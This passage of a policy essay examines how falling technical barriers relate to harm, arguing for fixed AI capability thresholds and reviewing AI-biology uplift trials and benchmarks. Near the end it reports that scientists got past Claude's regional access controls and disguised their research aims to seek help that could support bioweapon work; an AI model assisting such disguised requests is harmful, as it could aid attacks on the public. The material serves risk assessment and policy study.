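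Lost breakout time was also hard to regain. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* projected that even in the best case breakout time would be months rather than years. State Department officials agreed that a return to the deal would no longer restore the full year, because Iran would keep what it had learned about running better equipment.

Governments noticed Iran's breakout time shrinking, and they objected and negotiated throughout, but they did not stop it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. By the first strikes, breakout time had been weeks or less for more than three years. The United States had publicly assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, so those strikes did not follow any announced crossing of a line. They also ended most of the measurement of Iran's program. Inspectors left in June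 2025 and have not been able to visit the bombed sites since, and the Congressional Research Service calls the effect on Iran's ability to make weapons unclear.

### The wait after the warning

In all four cases, somebody qualified had described the problem years before the main response.

| Case | An early warning | A later response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-to-order DNA | Church's proposal, 2004 | Voluntary American guidance, 2010 | 6 years |
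| Computers | Stanford study, 1995 | New international measure of computing power, 2005 | 10 years |
| Drones | Miasnikov's report, 2004 | American law on threatening drones, 2018 | 14 years |
| Iran | Inspectors confirm the first breaches, 2019 | Air strikes, 2025 | 6 years |

The gaps are rough because they depend on what counts as a response. Counting the 1997 law would shorten the gap for computers to two years. For DNA, if only a legal duty to screen counts, the United States still had no response after 21 years.

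Cronin's explanation, that useful and profitable products are hard to restrict, fits DNA and computers well. It fits drones less well, because the authorities could have prepared defences without restricting sales. It doesn't fit Iran, where nobody in Washington was making money from the enrichment and the obstacle was that every available response looked damaging or dangerous. Better measurement would not have removed any of these obstacles, which suggests that better tests may not be enough to bring about action on AI.

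The responses also rarely restored the original barrier. DNA, drones and fast computers stayed cheap. Screening and anti-drone defences are new barriers that take time to build. Governments tried to restore the old barrier only in Iran, where they used force, and outsiders can't yet measure the results.

### Two fears that did not come true

All of these cases involve harm or alarm. To judge whether the pattern means much, we also need cases in which a barrier fell, experts warned of disaster, and it did not happen.

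Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export it only in a weakened form, with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys a codebreaker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to break as a 40-bit one. Officials feared that stronger products would stop them from reading the messages of criminals, terrorists and foreign governments, and Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, repeatedly warned Congress of this. Software companies and civil liberties groups replied that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits.

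In 2000, American courts began to count how often investigators encountered encryption in wiretaps. They reported it in 22 of the wiretaps that ended that year, and it did not stop investigators from reading the messages in any of them. The courts' figures for 2012 were the first to include wiretaps that encryption had defeated, and there were four. Meanwhile, strong encryption made it safe to shop and bank online.

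The limits themselves caused some harm. In 2015, fifteen years after the government abandoned them, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak export keys of the 1990s, which programmers had never fully removed.

The fear that officials expressed about encryption in the 1990s was partly justified. By the late 2010s investigators were encountering encryption in hundreds of wiretaps a year, and police forces still complain about it. The loss of access may have grown too slowly to notice in the first decade. But the catastrophe that officials described did not follow, and investigators found other ways to gather evidence.

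GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a more recent example. It could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company therefore released only a small version at first, followed by larger ones in May and August, and watched for misuse after each release. In November it published the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

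Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The version released in May scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI held back the full model longest, though its text was rated only slightly more credible than the August version's.

The caution probably did little to prevent the harm. In August 2019 two graduate students announced that they had built and released a copy of the full-size model, using about $50,000 of computing time, and no flood of fake news followed from that either. The fear was perhaps more premature than mistaken. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda campaigns had been using its much more capable later models, though with little success in reaching an audience.

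In both cases, as in the other four, the warnings came from informed people. That weakens the lesson one might take from the table of gaps, because almost every important technology has had a well-qualified critic. A historian who starts from a disaster and looks backwards will nearly always find an ignored warning, and hindsight bias will make it look clearer than it was. Studying disasters alone can't establish how often such warnings are followed by harm.

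### What six cases can show

In her review of Cronin's book, Deborah Avant wonders why it discusses dynamite and the Kalashnikov and not, say, other small arms. She calls this a quibble, but the choice matters a good deal because those two are famous for killing so many people.

In an invented example, 100 technologies become cheap and easy to use over a century, and five of them lead to serious harm. Someone who studies only those five will find that barriers fell before the harm every time. But barriers also fell for the other 95, so serious harm followed only 5% of the time. Falling barriers could still matter. If another 100 technologies had stayed expensive and only one had led to serious harm, the risk would have been five times as high among technologies whose barriers fell. Learning this would require counting the harmful cases in both groups of 100.

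Adding encryption and GPT-2 to the list shows that a falling barrier and a serious warning are not enough to produce a disaster. It doesn't show how often they do, because these two cases were also chosen, in their case for having turned out fairly harmless. Even four cases picked at random would prove little. If experts had given early warning in only half of all such cases, all four would include a warning about one time in sixteen.

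There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, to tell what separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones. One plausible explanation is that harm depends on whether a capable group with a motive is already waiting for the tool, as the Islamic State was. This fits the earlier finding that Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism depends heavily on how many people would try, but several other explanations would fit the cases equally well. In a related point about Cronin's theory, Avant argues that the features that supposedly make a technology attractive to violent groups, such as low cost, ease of use and many possible uses, are mostly the same ones that make it useful to everyone else.

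A few selected cases can still disprove a general claim. Iran is a clear counterexample to the claim that governments will act in time as long as somebody carefully measures and reports a growing danger, and the computer limits are a fairly good one. The drones over Mosul show that a slow fall in barriers can lead to a sudden rise in attacks. For AI and biology, these cases establish that a long, well-documented erosion of barriers could go without an adequate response. They don't establish how likely that is, or how likely serious harm would be if it happened.

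Researchers could run a better test using the lists governments publish of goods whose export they control. Governments remove or relax items on these lists as technology advances. Researchers could take a list from the 1990s, draw 50 of the relaxed items at random, and find out what happened to each over the next twenty years. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as a warning and what counts as harm. Some harm would stay secret, as it may have with the computers, so the count would be too low, but this would be the first sample of cases not chosen for their outcomes.

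## If the change is gradual, why draw a line at all?

When the United States raised its limit on computer exports from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, neither number marked a point where computers suddenly became dangerous. Any line across a gradual change has this weakness. The invented company planned to start its customer checks at a score of 70, but a model that scores 70 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 69. The same objection applies to 69 and 68, and so on down.

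Philosophers usually credit this form of argument to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain can't turn something that isn't a heap into one, so two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, and so on up to a million. The argument also works backwards: a million grains make a heap, and taking one away makes no difference, so a single grain is a heap.

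The same reasoning leads to opposite absurdities, so something must be wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) reports that most specialists agree on this but disagree about where the mistake is. Some think that "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. Others think that there are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, and that a statement is true if it holds on all of them. On every acceptable definition, a million grains make a heap and one grain does not. Each definition also has an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but that number differs from one definition to another.

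On either view, the difference between a grain and a heap is real even though nobody can say exactly where a heap begins. The same is true of AI companies' capability thresholds, which mostly depend on whether a model helps "significantly". A score of 70 is one acceptable way to make that word precise. A score of 65 or 75 might have worked as well, but 5 or 99 would not. So a company needs a reason for having a fixed number and for choosing one in that range, but not for choosing 70 over 69.

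### One more step

In *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015), the philosopher Stephen White describes passing a doughnut shop on his way to the train. Eating one doughnut would give him pleasure and make practically no difference to his health, however many he has already eaten. This is true every day, but he would regret eating one every day.

Warren Quinn published a harsher version of the problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down.

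In the first week he compares setting 0 with setting 1, feels no difference and takes the money. In the second week he does the same with settings 1 and 2, and the offer is just as good every week after that, so he keeps accepting. After 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would return all the money to have the device switched off, even though he preferred each setting to the one before.

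Quinn's solution is to choose a stopping point at the start, say 300, and keep to it. The number may be more or less random, as long as it gives an acceptable mixture of money and pain. At 300, the man notices that 301 feels the same and pays another $10,000. Quinn argues that a reasonable plan still binds him if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it. He knew from the start that 301 would feel like 300, so he has learned nothing that would justify a change. By this rule, a company could raise its threshold if it learned something new about the danger, but a model scoring 71 would not count as new information.

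White objects that a broken plan cannot explain what is wrong with going all the way to 1,000. Suppose the man never makes a plan, assumes he will stop in time, and doesn't. He has broken no plan, yet he has clearly gone wrong. His main error can't be the failure to plan either, because another man who also made no plan but happened to stop in time would have avoided it. White proposes judging each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the man adopted one. This seems right. By the same standard, an AI company that never announced a threshold could not defend a long series of small increases in risk by pointing out that it had broken no promise.

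There is also reason to doubt that every step was worth taking. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter in the book *Paradox Lost*, argues that pain can increase even if the person can't detect the change, and that this harm can outweigh a benefit he can detect. The man would give up $10 million to undo 1,000 steps, so the average step does him harm worth at least the $10,000 he is paid for it.

A risk can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose each release of a model brings benefits worth $50 million a year and adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The added risk costs $100 million a year on average, twice the benefit. No test could measure such a small change, so every release would look like a clear gain. If people could measure each increase, they could refuse the ones that cost too much. Since they can't, a line chosen in advance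 serves as a crude substitute.

The self-torturer suffers the harm from his own choices, whereas an AI company receives the income from a release while the public bears most of the risk. If the company stops, a competitor may carry on, so the company may need a line that several parties will respect.

### Noon at Grand Central

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon stands out, so each person can expect the other to think of it, even though it is no better for a meeting than 11:50.

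Schelling thought that enemies could settle on limits in the same way. During the Second World War, the main powers fighting in Europe had poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Both sides can arrive at a rule of "no gas" without meeting, but if some gas were allowed, they would be unlikely to arrive at the same limits on how much, where and against whom.

A clear line also makes a breach obvious. A small nuclear bomb might do less damage than a large conventional bombing raid, but everyone would know that the attacker had broken a rule, and the attacker would know that they knew. If the rule were only to avoid excessive damage, both sides could claim to be keeping it.

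A conspicuous line works when each side would rather keep to it as long as the other does. If one side gains by crossing it whatever the other does, the line only makes the breach easier to see.

### Ten players and 150 chips

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much it matters whether people know where a danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Each chip in the pool paid every player €0.05, but if the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, though neither was binding.

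If everyone bought 15 chips, the group would reach exactly 150. Each player would spend €6, get €7.50 from the pool and finish with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. A player who expected the others to buy 15 each had no selfish reason to buy fewer, because skipping the expensive chips would save €5 but lose the €15. Eight of the ten groups reached 150, and 56% of players bought exactly 15. In each of the other two groups, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised.

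Ten other groups knew that they needed 150 chips, but knew only that they would lose between €10 and €20 if they fell short. All ten reached the target. A third set of ten knew the size of the loss but not how many chips they needed. A computerised wheel would pick that number, between 100 and 200, after they had bought their chips. The average pool fell from 151 chips to 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had only a 7% chance of escaping it.

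The reason is in the value of one more chip. If the danger point could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each extra chip within the range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 from the pool, so an expensive chip returns €0.20 for €1. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole, but each player does better by leaving the purchase to someone else. More generally,

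value of a chip to its buyer = €15 ÷ width of the range + €0.05

With a range ten chips wide, a chip is worth €1.55 and selfish players should buy it. With a range twenty chips wide it is worth €0.80 and they should not. They break even at a width of about 15.8 chips.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

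| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups that made sure of avoiding it | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With the range of 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short of certainty still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With 140 to 160, every group bought too few chips to have any chance. (The figures in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and don't confirm the earlier result.)

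Groups did more when they faced an uncertain danger point than when they faced none, but not enough to prevent catastrophe. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), the same researchers report that groups bought an average of 49 chips when they faced no sudden loss, 77 when the danger point was uncertain, and 151 when they knew where it was.

The players made these choices once, with small sums of money, whereas governments and companies meet repeatedly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game with 240 participants in groups of six. Each player had $40, and if a group paid too little into a common account, its members lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew they needed to pay in $120. The rest knew only that the amount was between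 $0 and $240, and some of these groups received a better estimate halfway through.

On average, groups paid in $119 when they knew the amount and $101 when they stayed uncertain, so cooperation weakened but did not collapse. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–$132 raised the average to $124. Seven of the ten groups with this warning paid at least $120, compared with three of the ten without a warning, though with so few groups the difference could be chance. A vaguer warning, with a range of $84–$156, had no clear effect. This suggests that better evidence can help even when it arrives late, but it has to be precise.

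### Who decides where the loss falls?

These results don't transfer directly to AI and biology, because the experiments had a real point at which everyone lost money, while the chance that someone starts an outbreak probably has no such point. If people can't cooperate when a real danger point is slightly uncertain, one might expect a made-up line to be useless.

The uncertain groups could have set their own line at 200 chips, a conspicuous number that everyone knew would guarantee safety, but only 29% of players proposed it. The average proposal was 166, and the average pool was less than half that. Agreeing on a target did little good because players faced no penalty for ignoring it.

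A law can supply the consequence that gradual change lacks. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If a country would lose more from the restrictions than it gained by letting others do the work, it would want to join as long as others did. Nobody needed to know how much damage the ozone layer could take. Similarly, a government could ban the sale of any AI model that scores 70 or more unless the seller checks its customers. The danger would still rise gradually, but every company would know where the penalty began.

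### The trouble with lines

A company that faces a penalty at 70 will try hard to score 69. This is fine if the company makes the model less useful to an attacker, but it could also lower the score by testing less thoroughly. Even honest groups tend to aim for the line. The groups that needed 150 chips bought between 136 and 159, which left most of them little room for a member who broke a promise. In France, where many legal duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, economists have found unusually many firms just below that size.

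A line can also make people relax too early. In an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, groups had to reach an intermediate target halfway through a ten-round game. Payments rose towards the middle, dropped sharply after the intermediate target, and then rose again. Despite the drop, the groups with that target were slightly more likely to succeed in the end. But those groups still had a final target to reach, whereas a company whose model scores 50 may have nothing to aim for until it gets near 70.

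As models approach the line, people will also argue about whether they have crossed it, especially if the company described the line in words. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" from companies' policies of the time. He thought this vagueness did little harm while models failed even easy tests, because they were far from the line on almost any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, he warned, such wording leaves "a lot of room for interpretation".

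### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Karnofsky tries to keep the benefits of a line while reducing the room for argument. He uses the word "tripwire" for an ability that should trigger strong safeguards. A company commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model has that ability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. One of his six proposed tripwires is the ability to advise a person with a college education but no relevant expertise as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of carrying out a catastrophic chemical or biological attack.

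He reserves tripwires for dangers with some realistic chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and for safeguards that are expensive or take long to prepare. If a quick, cheap measure would reduce the risk, he thinks companies can adopt it as soon as the danger seems somewhat plausible. This removes much of the conflict between threshold and gradual thinking, because companies can add cheap precautions as the danger grows and only the costly ones have to wait for a threshold.

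To make a tripwire less vague, he pairs it with a "limit evaluation", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For the biological tripwire, an AI model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as the dangerous one. Such a test would be slow and expensive, so companies would usually use cheaper tests of abilities that a model would need in order to pass it. A model that clearly fails one of these cheaper tests would presumably fail the limit evaluation too, so the company would not need to run it.

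A model that passes the limit evaluation might still lack the dangerous ability, because success in a controlled test doesn't guarantee success in the real world. But no harder practical test would be left to settle the question. Karnofsky therefore argues that the company should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has crossed the tripwire, and act without waiting for the remaining doubt to be resolved.

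The weak point is the stretch between the two kinds of test. A model that passes all the cheap tests but hasn't yet taken the limit evaluation could be on either side of the tripwire, and the answer might take longer to arrive than the next model. Karnofsky also leaves enforcement and transparency aside, and he offers his tripwires as a starting point for debate. (Companies' experience with their own thresholds is the subject of a later section.)

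### Improving the line at 70

The invented company's line works only if outsiders can see when a model crosses it, the company has a margin in which to prepare, and a definite action follows. Outsiders can easily see a score on a fixed set of questions if the company publishes it or lets someone else run the test. The company should also publish how it ran the test, so that others can tell whether it got a score of 69 honestly.

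The margin depends mainly on lead time, the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it work. If the customer checks take eight months to set up, that is two releases, or six points, so the company needs to start at least six points early. A score on 100 questions could also easily be five points too low by chance, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. Subtracting both from 70 gives 59, the seventh version's score. The company should set a warning level there, a lower line at which closer assessment or early safeguards begin.

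A margin wide enough for steady growth may be far too narrow if the danger is multiplying. In the five-barrier example, an attempt had a 9.7% chance of success after seven releases and a 36% chance after eight. With a line at 10%, the seventh release would have been just under the line and the eighth far over it. The company should therefore work out its margin in months, using the fastest growth it considers plausible.

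The action has to cover the case where the safeguard isn't ready. Karnofsky proposes delaying the model. If the company hasn't committed to that, it may reach 71 with its checks half built. It will then be in much the same position as the self-torturer at 300, with a lot of money to gain from one more release that seems hardly different from the last.

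## What do tests of AI in biology show when read together?

The invented company judges its models by 100 fixed questions. Real tests of AI in biology range from questions like these to weeks of laboratory work. In a benchmark, a model answers fixed questions on its own, so the test is cheap enough to repeat for every release. Uplift trials cost more because they need human participants. Most have asked participants to write answers or plans, and only a few have had them do experiments.

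### Two early trials

In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published a trial in which 36 people, working in small teams, planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Expert judges found no significant difference between the plans made with and without a model. The average score was slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and all the groups' plans had serious flaws. The models' safeguards sometimes blocked requests for help.

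OpenAI published a larger trial the same month. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about biological threats, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Chance could explain both differences, and OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most.

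Neither trial was large enough to tell a small effect from none. Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed these and other studies in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They called the research young, often speculative, and weak in its methods and openness, and they concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They argued that anyone who claims AI raises the risk needs a convincing account of how it would lead to harm and a sound way to test that account. Several of them worked for Cohere, a company that sells AI models, so they had some interest in finding little risk. But their criticism of the research was fair, and it applies equally to reassuring studies. For example, a trial of written plans can't show whether anybody could carry them out.

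### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published a benchmark about practical problems in laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an article by people involved in the testing, says that 57 virologists helped develop the benchmark's 322 questions. Many questions came from difficulties in the virologists' own experiments, and the question writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine.

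A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong, often with a photograph, and lists up to ten or so possible answers. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that several may be right, and that only someone who picks exactly those gets the mark. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions in areas where they considered themselves expert. The best teams of experts reached about 40%, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45%.

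The test also ranked older models against individual experts. GPT-4o outscored 53% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, o1 89% and o3 95%. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so a public model had matched the typical expert on these questions for almost a year before any test could show it. People therefore learned all at once of an improvement that had happened over several releases.

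AI Frontiers concluded that giving hundreds of millions of people access to such skills would raise the chance of a deliberate release by orders of magnitude. That conclusion goes too far because it treats a model's ability to answer questions as a skill that everyone with an account now has, and it leaves out the other barriers to a release.

Scores have kept rising since. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers an OpenAI model from June 2026, which SecureBio tested with OpenAI's external safety filters switched off. The model scored about 54% on the virology test and did better than every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's own biologists also worked with the model and found its help valuable, though it still needed a person's judgement.

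A November 2026 result doesn't belong in the same series, though it looks similar. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model called Beam a score of 52%, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and behind only two of the 13 models compared. These models answered only the questions without pictures, on which experts scored 21.1%, and the report warns against comparing the results with scores on the full test.

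### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has repeatedly tested how much its models help people write plans or procedures. In a May 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, people without specialist training drafted plans for part of a biological attack. Those with the model averaged 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet, but each group had no more than about ten people. In a trial for Claude Opus 4.5 later that year, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as without it. In a trial of 33 people reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, trained biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without. Even the best plans had flaws that would have kept them from fully working.

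The three ratios, about 2.5, 2.0 and 1.7, don't show that Claude was becoming less useful, because Anthropic changed the participants and the task as well as the model. The ratio also depends on how well people do without AI. If they score 25%, AI can multiply their score by at most 4, but if they score 37%, the limit is about 2.7.

Anthropic tightened its safeguards partly because of these trials. The trials are good evidence that AI can improve written work in biology, though the company tested its own products and the groups were small.

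### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that stood in for more dangerous work, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

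The researchers' main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Nearly everyone failed, so the researchers could learn much less than they had hoped about whether AI helps. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The result fits anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected this only about one time in three.

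Other measures leaned towards a benefit. In the task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added afterwards, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the range includes no effect and some reduction in success.

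If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three unrelated tasks, it would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely. The researchers' estimate for all three was only 1.3, again with a wide range. One reason may be that the tasks were related, like the barriers discussed earlier. AI also seems to have helped with some tasks and not others.

The work in the trial was in some ways easier than a real attacker's would be, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and split the project into separate tasks. But the results may understate what people could do now, since the models date from mid-2025 and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them.

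### Bad advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge some readers' conclusion that the trial proved hands-on skill is the real barrier. Their team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

They concentrated on a choice of materials that people could work out entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made the right choice. But many had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Others used the wrong method. Only 29 people started the physical step with a choice that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

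The success rate at the physical step was therefore about 41%, not 21% (12 out of 56). If everyone who requested materials had received correct advice and done equally well, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted a wrong answer may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done.

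They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, which is some reason to expect more uplift in a new trial. But answering old questions correctly is still only a test on a computer, and a better model might only get people as far as the next step they can't do.

### The same models at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the laboratory trial, tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems that can be done on a computer. They had up to 13 hours for some of the problems. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%.

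The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but the figure is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect.

On the virology test, beginners scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But o3, one of the models they could use, had scored about 45% on the virology test by itself. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, so the beginners weren't getting all the help the models could give.

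The trial has weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the short written questions, and they switched between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer computer tasks, usually one each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. For one set of problems, the researchers gave all the participants the most useful scientific paper, and the AI group did no better than the group without it (53% against 58%). Once people have a good source, it may give them much of what a model offers.

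Hong's and Zhang's trials used much the same generation of models, so progress between models can't explain why one found a large effect and the other didn't. The most likely explanation is the difference between answering a question and finishing a physical job, though the participants and tasks differed too. Working scientists seem to have had a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory.

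### The argument about tacit knowledge

Long before these trials, two scholars argued that written information is a small part of what a biological weapon requires. Kathleen Vogel found that building the virus from made-to-order DNA in 2002 relied on craft skill that one laboratory had developed over years and that a reader could not get from the published paper. Ouagrham-Gormley found that even well-funded weapons programmes with trained scientists often struggled, because secrecy and poor management kept people from sharing what they knew.

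Moulange replies by citing the virology test. He argues that its questions capture a good deal of tacit knowledge, because they are about what went wrong in a real experiment and even specialists find them hard. He thinks the result disproves the claim that AI could never overcome such barriers. It doesn't disprove the weaker claim that the barriers still matter, and Moulange acknowledges that no written test can measure how well someone handles equipment.

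The two sides partly mean different things by tacit knowledge, which can be manual skill, judgement about a failed experiment, or the shared habits of a team that has worked together for years. The virology test measures judgement. Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley care at least as much about the team's shared habits, which none of these tests or trials measured.

The laboratory trial supports parts of both views. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But the task with the highest success rate was one that the researchers had expected to be hard because it needs practical skill. More than half of the beginners with only the internet managed it. The models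 also gave wrong answers to a problem that needed no practical skill. So hands-on skill is a barrier, but experts can be wrong about which tasks it makes hard.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, comes closer to testing laboratory judgement. It introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw results from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and failures. A high score would further weaken the argument from judgement, but the tasks don't test manual lab work.

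### Who gains the most?

Most of these trials recruited beginners. Moulange argues that people with intermediate skills stand to gain more from AI. A beginner may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers, while a leading expert needs little help.

The multiplied-barriers model gives a similar result. Suppose a project has five steps, and AI multiplies everyone's chance of getting through each step by 1.5, up to a maximum of 100%.

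| Person | Chance at each step without AI | All five steps without AI | All five steps with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 0.001% | 0.008% | Less than 0.01 |
| Some training | 50% | 3% | 24% | 21 |
| Leading expert | 98% | 90% | 100% | 10 |

Beginners far outnumber people with some training, but in this example the ratio would have to be about 3,000 to one for AI to add as many capable beginners as capable people with training.

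There is little evidence for Moulange's argument. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists with doctorates gained more than students, though chance could explain the difference. In the laboratory trial, the researchers found no sign that earlier experience in biology changed how much AI helped, but nearly all the participants were beginners. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experienced people. This gap is serious because companies' capability thresholds in biology mostly concern people with little scientific training. If Moulange is right, the danger from trained people could grow considerably before any trial of beginners detects it.

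### Five cases from real use

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked the users. All were working scientists, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. They had bypassed controls that keep Claude out of certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic also found about 35 separate research efforts that might be concerning.

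Anthropic could not establish whether anyone meant harm. Scientists who develop vaccines and treatments often use the same methods as someone making a weapon. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that one user had ties to a military research institute. He also cites Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who said that people rarely ask a model outright for a biological weapon. They ask for specialised help a little at a time, which makes any single request hard to judge.

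In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) treated the cases as a serious warning, writing that she was "very, very worried" and pointing out that no law had required Anthropic to act. But scientists may hide their location simply because Claude isn't available where they live, and hide their purpose because the safeguards also block legitimate research. Anthropic did not name the scientists or their institutions, partly to protect research that might be legitimate, so outside biologists have little evidence for choosing between these interpretations.

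The figure of 35 also can't show whether such activity is growing without a count from an earlier month or the number of biologists who use Claude. The cases show that trained scientists were seeking this kind of help from AI, which fits Moulange's concern. But a company that looks for suspicious research in biology will mostly find researchers, so the cases don't show that beginners are harmless.

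### Can the results form one series?

The natural next step is to put the trials in date order and look for a trend.

| Published | Participants | Work | Result without AI | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 36 people (RAND) | Written plans | – | No significant difference |
| January 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates (OpenAI) | Written answers | – | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
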